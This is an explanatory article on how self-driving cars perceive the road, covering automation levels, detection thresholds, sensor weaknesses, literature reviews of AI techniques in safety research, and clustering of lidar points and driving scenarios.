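# Computer vision, neural networks and clustering in the safety of self-driving cars

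## How a self-driving car perceives the road

In a self-driving car, a computer system does some or all of the driving. To steer and brake, the system needs current information about where the lanes run, what colour the traffic lights show, which other road users are nearby and how they are moving. Engineers call the software that produces this information perception. In current cars, perception is mostly learned, meaning that engineers fit a model to a large set of examples instead of writing rules for what a car or a cyclist looks like.

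Computer vision is the task of extracting information from images, by any method. A neural network is a kind of model made of layers of simple units whose numerical weights are set by training. Engineers did computer vision without neural networks for years, and some still do. Clustering is a way of grouping data points by similarity without labelled examples. In a car, it can sort laser measurements into separate objects.

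### Who is watching the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The document discourages the word "self-driving" because people use it inconsistently. At Level 1 a feature handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road the whole time, since even a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to every event. From Level 3 upwards the system does all of the driving while it is running. A Level 3 system still needs a person who can take over when prompted, though that person need not watch the road in the meantime. If a Level 4 or 5 system cannot go on, it has to bring the car to a safe state without a person's help,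 for instance by pulling over.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, draws the line in the same place. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* classes Level 2 as driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. The distinction matters for perception because a human should be watching the road when a driver assistance feature misses a pedestrian, and may brake in time, while a driverless car has no human on board to correct the software's mistake.

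A driving automation level means little without its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which the manufacturer designed the feature to work. When Dong and Cappuccio (2023) reviewed Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in *Applications of Computer Vision in Autonomous Vehicles*, its approval in Nevada covered only suitable freeway sections at up to 40 mph. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, treats the level and the ODD together as a promise that the developer makes to the public. That promise is about design, and including night in an ODD does not make the perception software work at night.

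### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a sequence of modules, and several of them process information about the pedestrian before the car slows down.

The sensors deliver raw, unlabelled data, which consist of pixels from the cameras, a cloud of points from the lidar and echoes from the radar. The detector searches these data for objects and gives each one a box that marks its place and size, a class such as "pedestrian", and a score. The tracker then matches each new box to boxes from earlier frames to build a history of the object. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, this gives every object an ID and an estimated velocity. The prediction module forecasts the tracked pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, for example across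 the car's lane. The planner works out a trajectory for the car that stops short of that path, and the control module converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

Each module depends on the output of the one before it, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, the tracker has nothing to follow and the planner has no predicted path to avoid. Some designs reduce this dependence. Autoware, for example, also gives the planner a grid that shows the probability that each patch of ground holds an obstacle and marks patches the sensors cannot see as unknown. A pedestrian the detector misses may still appear in the grid as an obstacle, but without a class or a predicted path.

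The car must also detect pedestrians early enough to stop. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculated how far away a pedestrian must be for automatic emergency braking to succeed at 30 km/h. The car travels about 3.3 metres during the 0.4 seconds they allowed for processing, then about 11.8 metres while braking on a slippery surface. They rounded these distances up to 4 and 12 metres, then added a 2-metre margin and another 4 metres because they measured from the rear axle rather than the bumper, for a total of 22 metres. Under these assumptions, a detector that first reports the pedestrian at 15 metres is too late, even if its bounding box is exact. Every further tenth of a second of processing adds another 0.8 metres to the distance needed.

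### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera captures fine detail and colour, so it is the sensor that can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so the software has to estimate it from the geometry of the image. Lidar sends out laser pulses and, in the most common design, times their echoes. This produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that gives the shape and distance of whatever reflected the light. Radar uses radio waves in a similar way to measure distance, direction and speed, but it is too coarse to show much about what an object is.

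The last column below draws on the catalogue of faults for each sensor in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). The ratings for rain, fog and night come from *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025).

| Sensor | Rain | Fog | Night | Typical trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Poor | Poor | Medium | Glare, low sun, drops or condensation on the lens |
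| Lidar | Medium | Poor | High | Light scattered by fog or rain; no echo from very absorptive surfaces; interference from other lidars |
| Radar | High | High | High | Reflections that produce "ghost" objects; dirt on the cover |

Sensor ratings are judgements, and reviewers differ. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates cameras poor at night and lidar poor in bad weather generally.

Most developers of driverless cars combine the sensors so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, places short-range lidars alongside its cameras to attach an accurate distance to what the image contains, which helps with people close to the car. Tesla relies on cameras alone. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo found in training its models that visibility was far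 better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed. Waymo has an obvious interest in that result, but the physics also supports it. Still, three sensors give less protection than their number suggests, because fog weakens cameras and lidar at the same time, and the car must then rely mostly on radar, the coarsest of the three. Possenti and colleagues add that combining the data can hide both that a sensor has degraded and which one is at fault.

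### Training a network to detect

Older detectors used features that people chose by hand. Shivanna and Guo (2023), in *Object Detection, Recognition, and Tracking Algorithms for ADASs*, give the example of a rule that looks for four wheels and a windshield. Such rules are easy to understand, but they fail on anything their writers did not foresee.

A neural network learns its features from data, and the pedestrian detectors that Feifel and colleagues built show the usual procedure. People draw a box around each pedestrian in a collection of street images. The network, whose weights start from earlier training on general photographs, takes a small batch of these images and predicts each pedestrian's centre and height. A formula called the loss expresses the gap between these predictions and the human labels as one number. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce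 the loss, and the cycle repeats with the next batch. Feifel and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 rounds of eight images each. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network applies the same arithmetic to new images.

The detector learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled training images, not from a written definition. Engineers therefore cannot read the code to find out whether it will report someone in a wheelchair or someone half hidden by a van, and have to test it instead.

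### The confidence score and its threshold

A detector gives every box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Many boxes score low, so engineers set a threshold and the system discards any box below it.

A detector can fail to report a real object (a missed detection) or report one that is not there (a false detection). To count these errors, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) follows a common convention. The detector's box matches a labelled pedestrian's box if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover together. The miss rate is the fraction of labelled pedestrians without a match.

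Lowering the confidence threshold makes a detector keep more boxes. Some contain real people, so misses fall, but others contain shadows or signposts, so false detections rise. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows both effects for two well-known detectors in a traffic scene. When the threshold was lowered from 80% to 50%, YOLOv5 found pedestrians it had missed before. Faster R-CNN, which had already reported a non-existent pedestrian with 89% confidence, reported a second one. Lowering the threshold cannot fix every miss. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) treats separately the objects for which a detector produces no box, or only one scoring below 0.1.

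Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each error is. A false detection may cause a needless slowdown, while a miss can cause a collision and, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, point out, leaves no trace while the car is driving. They propose stating the exchange rate openly. Let λ be the number of false detections one would accept to avoid a single miss, and let p be the probability that a given box is a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false detections on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when λp is at least 1 − p, which works out as

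p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

Someone who would accept 99 false detections to avoid one missed pedestrian should keep every box with at least a 1% chance of being real. This rule requires the true probability p that a box is real, but a raw confidence score may not be that probability. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 are real, so Taylor and colleagues estimate p with a second model.

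The same work shows that a detection threshold that works in daylight can fail at night. Taylor and colleagues took a ready-made detector and set its threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night it missed between 28% and 36%. New thresholds set on night images brought the misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. The detector had been trained on general photographs and not retrained for driving, so a commercial car should do much better. A tracker can also remove many false detections that last for only one frame, but it helps less with errors that persist, as those caused by darkness can.

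This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the data used to develop a system and those on the road. Here the threshold was set using data from clear days, but the car was driving at night. The shift can happen well inside the ODD, for example when a manufacturer allows night driving but has too few night images in its data. The detector will still produce boxes and scores as before.

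### Separate modules or one network

The account so far assumes a chain of modules, which Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, still describe as the predominant design, with learned models inside the modules. An end-to-end model is instead a single network that turns sensor data into a driving path or command, and engineers train it as a whole for that final result. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain that this approach is appealing because a detector can improve on its own test without the car driving any better, and because every hand-over between modules loses information. Many end-to-end systems still keep detection and prediction as inner stages and train them jointly with the planner, so the border between the two designs is blurred. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building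 networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo rejects a purely end-to-end model in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) because its decisions are hard to understand. Yet Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is also trained end to end and still produces an explicit list of objects and sends each planned path through a separate check. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* emphasizes that overlap. The list of objects matters for safety work because engineers can compare it with the real scene and count the missed pedestrians. If a network outputs only a path, engineers may first notice a miss when the car does not slow down.

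## Which AI techniques dominate safety research, and why

The claim that computer vision, neural networks and clustering dominate research on the safety of self-driving cars is hard to test because it mixes a task, a family of models and a way of grouping data. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images is doing computer vision, so reviewers may count a paper about it under computer vision, neural networks or both.

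*Safety and Risk Analysis of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a lane finder that uses computer vision without a neural network. The program turns each video frame grey, blurs it slightly so that specks are not mistaken for edges, and measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. Changes above an upper limit count as edges, changes below a lower limit do not, and the program examines the pixels in between more closely. It then ignores everything outside a triangle of road ahead and searches the remaining edges for straight lines at least 100 pixels long, allowing gaps of up to 50 pixels. A person chose the brightness limits, the minimum line length and the maximum gap. For curved roads, the paper adds colour filters for yellow and white paint, and it warns that some yellow and white markings are not lane lines.

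### What the literature reviews found

A systematic literature review uses fixed search terms and selection rules so that another team could repeat it. Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence*, searched seven databases for papers up to April 2018 that combined safety, artificial intelligence and autonomous vehicles. The search returned 4,870 entries, of which they kept 59. Most of the entries, 3,999, came from SpringerLink, which could not limit a search to titles, abstracts and keywords. When the team applied that limit themselves, 230 entries remained, and removing duplicates left 97. They then dropped 11 that were book chapters, editorials, notes or reports, and 27 that did not fit the subject.

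Neural networks appeared in 13 of the 59 papers. Support vector machines, an older learning method that separates two classes of examples by the widest possible margin, appeared in 10. Fuzzy logic, which reasons with degrees of truth, appeared in five, and k-means, a standard clustering method, in one. Neural networks therefore led, but the counts are too small to establish by how much. Fourteen papers discussed AI in general without naming a technique, so neural networks appeared in 22% of all the papers and 29% of those that named one. Another tally in the same review gives a total of 15 papers instead of 13, with eight using neural networks alone and seven combining them with something else.

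Nascimento and colleagues sorted the papers by subject. Perception was the largest, with 21 papers, about a third of the total, followed by navigation and control with 13. Most of the perception papers dealt with computer vision and detection, such as finding lanes, pedestrians or traffic lights, and 11 of them used neural networks.

Later reviews of self-driving cars also put neural networks first. *Artificial Intelligence and Software Modeling Approaches in Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Management* (Abbasi and Rahmani, 2023) covers research on software and system design. Of the studies it reviewed, 63% used AI, and deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers, was the most common kind at 34%. That 34% could be a share of all the studies, in which case more than half of those using AI used deep learning, or a share of only the AI studies, in which case deep learning appeared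 in about a fifth of the total.

Rios Peña and Baca Marroquin (2024), in *Artificial intelligence algorithms used in autonomous driving to reduce private vehicle accidents*, reviewed 115 articles and also ranked neural networks first. The rest of their list is path planning, sensor fusion, radar object detection and rule-based systems. Path planning is a task neural networks can perform, so the list does not rank competing techniques. They also report reading 360 articles and rejecting 254, which would leave 106, not 115.

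Outside road transport, the ranking can change. Wang and Chung (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems*, sorted 92 papers from fields that included nuclear power, aircraft and subsea oil equipment. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, came first with 35 papers. Deep neural networks had 28 and other neural networks had 17, so neural networks lead with 45 if the two groups are combined. Wang and Chung separated them because the deep-network papers mostly concerned image classification.

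The papers in that count also differ in how they treat the AI technique. Most of the Bayesian papers use it as a tool, for example to estimate a plant's reliability or trace a fault to its cause. In the deep-network papers, the neural network is usually what needs checking, and 24 of the 28 concern testing, verification or robustness guarantees. A single ranking of AI techniques in safety research therefore mixes safety tools with systems whose own safety is being studied, so any claim that neural networks dominate needs to specify their role.

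*The usefulness of artificial intelligence for safety assessment of different transport modes* (Tselentis, Papadimitriou and van Gelder, 2023) compared road, rail, sea and air. The most popular methods it found were neural networks, support vector machines, Bayesian models and hidden Markov models, which infer an unseen state from a sequence of observations. Neural networks appeared in every area it examined except the detection of incidents at sea. The most recent of the reviews, *A Systematic Review on Risk Management and Enhancing Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), sorts 33 studies by safety task and does not rank techniques. The tasks are finding faults, avoiding collisions, keeping the system reliable, verification and validation, and measuring safety. Perception has no separate heading and is treated mainly as a place where faults arise.

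| Review | Field | Papers kept | Years covered | Leading techniques | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nascimento and colleagues | Self-driving cars | 59 of 4,870 | 1987 to April 2018 | Neural networks 13, support vector machines 10 | 1 paper (k-means) |
| Wang and Chung | All safety-critical systems | 92 of 3,087 | 1995 to 2020 | Bayesian networks 35, deep networks 28, other neural networks 17 | No category |
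| Tselentis and colleagues | Road, rail, sea, air | 54 of 2,874 | 1995 to 2021 | Neural networks, support vector machines, hidden Markov and Bayesian models | Named as a main approach; k-means less frequent |
| Rios Peña and Baca Marroquin | Self-driving cars | 115 of 553 | 2019 to 2023 | Neural networks first | Not among the leaders |
| *A Systematic Review on Risk Management and Enhancing Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles* | Self-driving cars | 33 of 200 | 2015 to 2025 | Not ranked | Not counted |

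### How the counting shapes the result

A literature review's search terms limit which papers it can find. Nascimento and colleagues searched for "artificial intelligence", "machine intelligence" and "machine learning", but not for "deep learning", "computer vision" or "clustering". Their review could include a paper on grouping lidar points only if its title, abstract or keywords also mentioned safety, AI and autonomous vehicles. Wang and Chung included "neural network" and "Bayesian" among their search terms, and those two families ranked highest. Their result may still be correct, but the choice of terms weakens any conclusion about techniques they did not search for by name.

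The choice of sources matters as much. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) began with 14,996 publications, 5,817 of them from a single computer vision conference, so any tally of subjects in that collection would favour computer vision. The review's purpose was to find ways to test and verify AI rather than to rank techniques, so this bias does it little harm.

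Newer reviews also repeat old counts. A 2023 review by Tselentis and colleagues took its list of the most common methods in autonomous vehicle research from Nascimento and colleagues, whose count ended in April 2018. This is partly why the two reviews agree about self-driving cars.

Clustering gets its strongest support from Tselentis and colleagues, who name it as one of five main approaches in transport safety, alongside regression, classification, optimisation and neural networks, and call it probably the favourite among methods that learn without labels. Their examples are mostly of sorting drivers into types, recognising driving patterns and grouping similar accidents. Even so, they found k-means less often than the leading methods, and mainly in road transport. Garikapati and Shetiya (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, list k-means beside YOLOv3, a neural detector, among the techniques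 developed for perception, but they do not count how often researchers used it.

None of these reviews puts clustering near the top by number of papers, but they may undercount it. Clustering is often one step of a larger job, both in the car and in the analysis of test data, so a reviewer who records the main technique of each paper will tend to miss it.

### Why neural networks took over perception

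Lane lines are among the easiest things on the road to define because road authorities paint them in standard colours, yet the rule-based lane finder described above still confuses them with other paint. Pedestrians have no standard colour or outline. They crouch, carry umbrellas, push bicycles and stand half behind parked cars, and a rule loose enough to cover all these cases would also match many signposts. Wäschle and colleagues describe the general problem as an unknown environment. A lane-keeping system has a clear purpose, but the weather and road markings vary so much that engineers can test only part of what it will meet. Learning from examples does not remove that difficulty, but it spares engineers from describing every case in words or numbers.

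Engineers gave up hand-written descriptions in stages. In an intermediate stage, people designed the features and a learning method made the decision. One such feature, the histogram of oriented gradients, describes an image patch by the directions of its edges. Haar-like features compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Each appears in three of the papers that Nascimento and colleagues reviewed. A support vector machine could then learn from labelled examples which patterns of edges belonged to pedestrians, but it could use only the information in the features that people had designed.

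Some systems combined several approaches. Tselentis and colleagues describe a 2016 design by Jeon, Hwang and Moon that used a single camera on real roads. It detected pedestrians with histograms of gradients and a support vector machine, found traffic lights by their edges, and used a neural network as an additional classifier.

A deep network removes the hand-designed stage, because training sets both the early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the later layers, which decide what the object is. The approach first succeeded on ordinary photographs, when a deep network called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a public test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. The right answer was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. Driving research followed. Garikapati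 and Shetiya find that deep-network algorithms outnumbered other kinds of AI and machine-learning algorithms from 2013, though they say little about how they counted. By 2015 Huval and colleagues had used more than 630,000 labelled images to train a network to find cars and lanes on highways, according to a summary by Tselentis and colleagues.

Labelled data of this kind strengthened the trend, because more examples can improve a trained network, while a fixed rule changes only when someone rewrites it. Public datasets such as Cityscapes and nuScenes also let teams train on the same road scenes and compare scores on the same test. A better score gives a team a clearer result to publish than a method that is easier to check but slightly less accurate. That incentive probably explains part of neural networks' lead in the literature, separately from any advantage on the road. Tselentis and colleagues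 attribute the spread of neural networks to their performance on images, and add that the networks need large training samples.

Cameras also help explain why deep networks dominate. They are cheap, so a research group can work on camera perception without buying a lidar, and they produce the kind of data on which deep networks first succeeded. Sensor prices are the least documented of these causes, and none of the reviews measures how much they have influenced what people study.

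### What developers now put in cars

In the papers up to 2018, neural networks were mainly a perception tool. Nascimento and colleagues found that fuzzy logic was the most common technique in the papers on control. Leading developers have since extended neural networks well beyond perception. Waymo uses end-to-end training, and Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use networks that turn sensor data into steering. These companies differ over how much to leave outside the network, but none proposes returning to hand-designed features for recognising pedestrians.

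The companies' accounts are stronger evidence about neural networks than about clustering. When developers describe their systems publicly, they name the large models but have little reason to mention a short routine that groups laser points, so their cars may use clustering even if the descriptions omit it.

Because of the change since 2018, safety assessors can no longer treat "neural network" and "perception" as nearly the same subject. They learn very little from hearing that a car uses a neural network, and need to know which decisions the network makes.

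### Papers that use AI and papers about its risks

Nascimento and colleagues also recorded that 48 of the 59 papers presented AI as reducing the risk of driving and 11 as adding to it. These counts reflect what the researchers assumed or argued, so they don't show that AI makes cars safer. Many of the 48 propose a lane detector, a way of recognising traffic lights or a control method. A paper can report that its detector recognises more pedestrians than an earlier one without showing that a car fitted with it would have fewer crashes.

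The 11 papers on risk are no better as a measure of which techniques dominate. Five dealt with fault forecasting (including testing and validation), four with ethics and policy, and two with dependability and trust. Most were theoretical and reported no experiments.

All 11 critical papers considered the system as a whole, and no paper in the set examined how AI in a single component, such as the perception software, might add to the danger. Nascimento and colleagues called for more critical work on individual components. For anyone who has to show that a detector is safe, this gap matters more than the ratio of 48 to 11, because an engineer can't learn from a general argument about risk which pedestrians the detector will miss.

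Some of the missing work existed elsewhere or came soon afterwards. Of the 24 papers on testing, verifying or guaranteeing deep networks in Wang and Chung's review, 23 date from 2017 or later. Not all of them are about driving, and a search that required "autonomous vehicle" in the title, abstract or keywords would have missed many. In Wäschle and colleagues' collection, publications on testing rose from 72 in 2015 to 105 in 2021, those on verification from 16 to 30 and those on robustness from 6 to 27. Perez Cerrolaza et al. (2023), who surveyed industry and transport, describe the research on building safety-critical systems with AI as "vast and fragmented".

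These figures show growth, but not whether research on risk has caught up with research on use. Wäschle and colleagues excluded papers on improving systems with AI, so their collection has no such papers to compare with the 105 on testing. The total number of AI papers also rose over the same years. A fair comparison would need one team to apply the same search terms and coding to both kinds of paper, year by year, and none of these reviews does that.

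The number of papers on a risk is also a poor measure of whether anyone has solved it. In 2025, *A Systematic Review on Risk Management and Enhancing Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles* still lists verification of learned components as a research gap, eight years after most early papers on verifying deep networks began to appear. It notes that verification methods usually work on simplified models or small networks and do not scale to a full driving system.

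## What clustering does, in the car and in testing

Clustering ranks low in the literature reviews, but it is used both in the car and in testing. In the car, it groups laser points into objects. In testing, engineers use it to sort recorded driving into types of situation, and to sort the images on which a network has failed. Nobody labels the groups in advance for these jobs, and a clustering program returns groups whether or not they mean anything, so engineers need some other way to judge the result.

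### K-means and DBSCAN

K-means, the best-known clustering method, needs the number of groups, K, in advance. It starts with K initial centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and repeats the two steps until the assignments stop changing.

K-means works badly on laser data because nobody knows beforehand how many objects are on the road and because objects differ so much in size. Suppose a lidar returns points from the side of a 10-metre truck and from a pedestrian standing 1 metre behind it. Even if k-means starts with one centre in the middle of the truck and one on the pedestrian, the halfway point between them is 8 metres from the front of the truck, so the last 2 metres of truck are grouped with the pedestrian. Repeating the steps makes the error worse because the pedestrian's centre moves towards the truck.

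Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, objected that methods of this kind can produce only convex groups, which have no bends or hollows. They proposed DBSCAN, which follows dense regions of any shape and works out the number of groups itself. It has two parameters, a search radius called ε (epsilon) and a minimum number of points called MinPts, and it runs as follows:

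1. Count the points that lie within ε of each point.
2. Mark a point as a core point if its count reaches MinPts.
3. Start a group from a core point that has no group yet, and add every point within ε of it. Whenever an added point is also a core point, add the points within ε of that one too, until the group stops growing.
4. Repeat step 3 until every core point has a group.
5. Treat the points left over as noise.

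### Grouping laser points into objects

The right value of ε depends on the spacing of the laser points, which grows with distance. Two neighbouring beams 0.2 degrees apart (0.0035 radians) strike a surface facing the sensor about 3.5 cm apart at 10 metres and 35 cm apart at 100 metres. With ε at 30 cm, a point on a car 10 metres away has about eight neighbours on either side along the same scan line, and the car forms one group. At 100 metres the next point along the line is more than ε away, so the car breaks up into isolated points, which DBSCAN discards as noise. Surfaces that the beams strike at a slant break up at shorter distances. If the side of a car is turned 60 degrees away from the sensor, the gaps between its points double, and the side breaks up beyond about 43 metres while the rear still forms a group.

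One remedy is to let the radius grow with distance. *Viewpoint Recommendation for Point Cloud Labeling through Interaction Cost Modeling* (2026) sets DBSCAN's radius from each point's distance and the lidar's angular resolution. But a radius wide enough for a distant car also joins distant pedestrians walking side by side.

Driving software often uses a simpler relative of DBSCAN called Euclidean clustering. In Autoware.Auto's *euclidean_cluster*, two points belong to the same cluster if a chain of points connects them and every link is shorter than a threshold. The software measures links on the ground plane, ignoring height, and drops clusters with too few points. It does not test for core points, so a few stray points between two objects can join them. Autoware sets the threshold at 0.7 metres by default and accepts clusters of 10 to 1,000 points. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart both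 horizontally and vertically, a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall returns only about seven points at 100 metres, which is below the minimum. A nearby truck can return more than 1,000 points, which is above the maximum.

Grouping errors come in two kinds, merged objects and split objects. If a pedestrian is standing against a parked van, the software may merge the two into one group. When the pedestrian steps away, the box around the group grows a little, but the tracker still follows one large object that hardly moves, so the prediction module doesn't forecast the pedestrian's path. If the software groups points up to 0.7 metres apart, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes half a second to become a separate group. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 4 metres in that time without braking for the pedestrian. Merging can also cause needless braking when the combined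 box extends into the car's lane.

Splitting one object into several clusters causes different errors. If each piece of a split car has too few points to count as an object, the software misses the car. If the software keeps the pieces, they can change from frame to frame, and the tracker may calculate the wrong speeds for them. A truck crossing the road can appear as two short objects with a gap between them, and a planner that treated the gap as open road would brake too late.

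Besides distance, *FLIC* (2020) attributes splitting to beams that bounce away and never return to the sensor, which leaves holes in an object. It links each point to some more distant points as well as to its direct neighbours, so that a group can bridge the hole. An object can also split when another in front hides its middle. *Towards Multi-Object Detection and Tracking in Urban Scenario under Uncertainties* (2018) uses the tracker, which has stored the object's full size from an earlier frame, to merge the pieces. Since this could also merge two neighbouring objects, the software first compares the merged box with the expected size.

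Merging has proved harder to fix than splitting. *Low Latency Instance Segmentation by Continuous Clustering for LiDAR Sensors* (2023) greatly reduced splitting by searching a wider area around each point, but neither the wider search nor an additional test of the shape of the surface between points helped with merged objects.

### Where learned segmentation has taken over

Most current systems use a neural network for at least part of this work. A segmentation network gives every laser point a class, such as "car" or "road", and in many designs a second learned stage separates the individual cars. Autoware's *Perception Component Reference Implementation Design* relies mainly on learned detectors, with a typical range of 90 to 120 metres. It includes an optional clustering detector for objects that the others detect poorly, but recommends against using it where processing time is critical.

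Sautier, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering is back*, argue that the second learned stage is unnecessary. Their method, ALPINE, takes the class of each point from a network and then clusters each class separately. It ignores the height of the points, links each point to its 32 nearest neighbours and cuts every link longer than a threshold. Points that remain connected form one object. The threshold for a class is the shorter side of a typical object, which they looked up on the web (1.8 metres for European cars). Cars parked closer together than this merge, so if a group does not fit into a typical object's box enlarged by 30%, the method lowers the threshold until the group divides.

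They scored the results by panoptic quality, a score out of 100 that falls when a method misses objects, invents them or outlines them badly. On SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled lidar scans from around Karlsruhe, ALPINE without the box check scored 65.5 and DBSCAN 56.7, both working from the same network's classes. Replacing the learned second stage with ALPINE in six published systems raised every score by less than one point. They also tried a threshold that grew with distance and found it slightly worse than a fixed one. This is consistent with the worked example above, because a threshold of 1.8 metres easily spans gaps of 35 cm. Clustering each class separately makes so wide a threshold usable, because a pedestrian's points cannot join a car's.

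In another of their tests, ALPINE's grouping scored 96.2 on the nuScenes dataset with perfect classes, while perfect grouping with a network's classes scored only 83.2. So for known types of object, an engineer gains more from improving the network than from improving the clustering. However, both scores are averages over whole datasets, so merging a few pedestrians at a bus stop into one object hardly changes them.

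Clustering is harder to replace for objects that belong to no known class, such as a mattress that has fallen off a van. A network trained on a fixed list of classes may give such an object the wrong class or none. *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (2019) picks out the points that match no known object, then groups them with DBSCAN, using a distance that combines how far apart two points are on the road with how different their learned features are. Learned methods are also being applied to this problem. Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, train a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar objects and use that uncertainty to separate them out. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark with 19 known classes, tests methods that give each point an anomaly score and label it an "outlier" if the score exceeds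 a fixed threshold.

Grouping laser points by shape and position alone cannot establish whether a car needs to avoid an unknown object. Autoware lists smoke, water splashes, newspapers and plastic bags among the things a car need not avoid, yet all of them can produce laser points that form a clear group. A system that brakes for every unknown group will therefore brake for plastic bags, but if it ignores small groups to prevent this, it will sometimes hit something solid.

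Clustering can also help train a detector before the car is on the road. *Enhancing Pseudo-Boxes via Data-Level LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Unsupervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes methods that cluster moving points, draw a box around each group and use the boxes as training labels. Nobody has to label the data by hand, but the boxes have no class and are often incomplete where points are sparse. A detector trained on them can learn those faults.

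For known objects, engineers can check a grouping against scans in which people have marked each object. Entropy measures, such as those in the 2023 work on continuous clustering, score splits and merges separately and do not depend on the object's class. A car's splitting score is 0 if all its points are in one group and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if they fall into two equal halves. The reference labels may be unreliable. Sautier and colleagues point out that software generated the object labels in nuScenes and nobody corrected them by hand. Unknown objects on the road have no reference labels, so the best available check is consistency over time. A real object should keep its size and move smoothly from one frame to the next. A plastic bag may also pass this check, because it only tests whether the points belong together and not whether the car should brake.

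### Sorting recorded driving into scenarios

Developers test driving software on scenarios, which are short episodes such as another car cutting in. Recordings contain far too many scenarios to test each one, so developers usually group similar scenarios and draw tests from each group, as *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) describes. They can then say that the tests cover every type of scenario, but the value of that claim depends on how they formed the groups.

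In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the number of groups. They cut three-second scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each scenario included up to nine vehicles, described by their positions and speeds. A neural network compressed each scenario into a short list of numbers and assigned it to the nearest of a fixed number of learned representatives, much as k-means assigns points to centres. They tried 64, 128 and 256 representatives, though the network with 256 used only 253.

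To decide whether a collection of scenarios is complete, they treated the groups like picture cards that a collector draws at random. They added one imaginary group that the recordings had missed, gave it a small probability, and simulated how many scenarios one must draw to have a 95% chance of seeing every group at least once. The number of scenarios required was:

| Groups | Missing group occurs once in 1,000 | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
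|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The training data held 9,841 scenarios. By the first column, that is more than enough for 64 groups but less than a third of what 128 groups require, so whether the data suffice depends on how many groups the engineers chose. The rarest group determines the requirement, because a 95% chance of seeing something that occurs with probability p takes about 3/p draws. A group that contains only one of the 9,841 scenarios would need nearly 30,000 draws. Roßberg and colleagues treat the figures as approximations because they had to cut the number of simulations. They had also balanced the data to make changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right and staying in lane about equally common, so the group frequencies differ from those in real traffic.

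Using more groups improved some measures of quality. The representatives resembled their scenarios more closely, and in the average group on the test data, the main vehicle's next actions were less mixed. Measures like these tend to improve as groups are added, and they would be perfect if every scenario had its own group. The network's forecasts of whether a vehicle would change lane did not improve. Roßberg and colleagues concluded that no reliable measure of the right number of groups exists yet.

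The features matter at least as much, because two scenarios that differ only in something nobody recorded will fall in the same group. The features in highD describe the movements of vehicles but not light, rain or low sun, so a cut-in at noon and one into a setting sun are the same type, and one sunny test counts as covering both. That may be acceptable for testing a planner, but the omitted conditions are the ones most likely to make a detector miss, so this kind of coverage is almost no evidence about perception.

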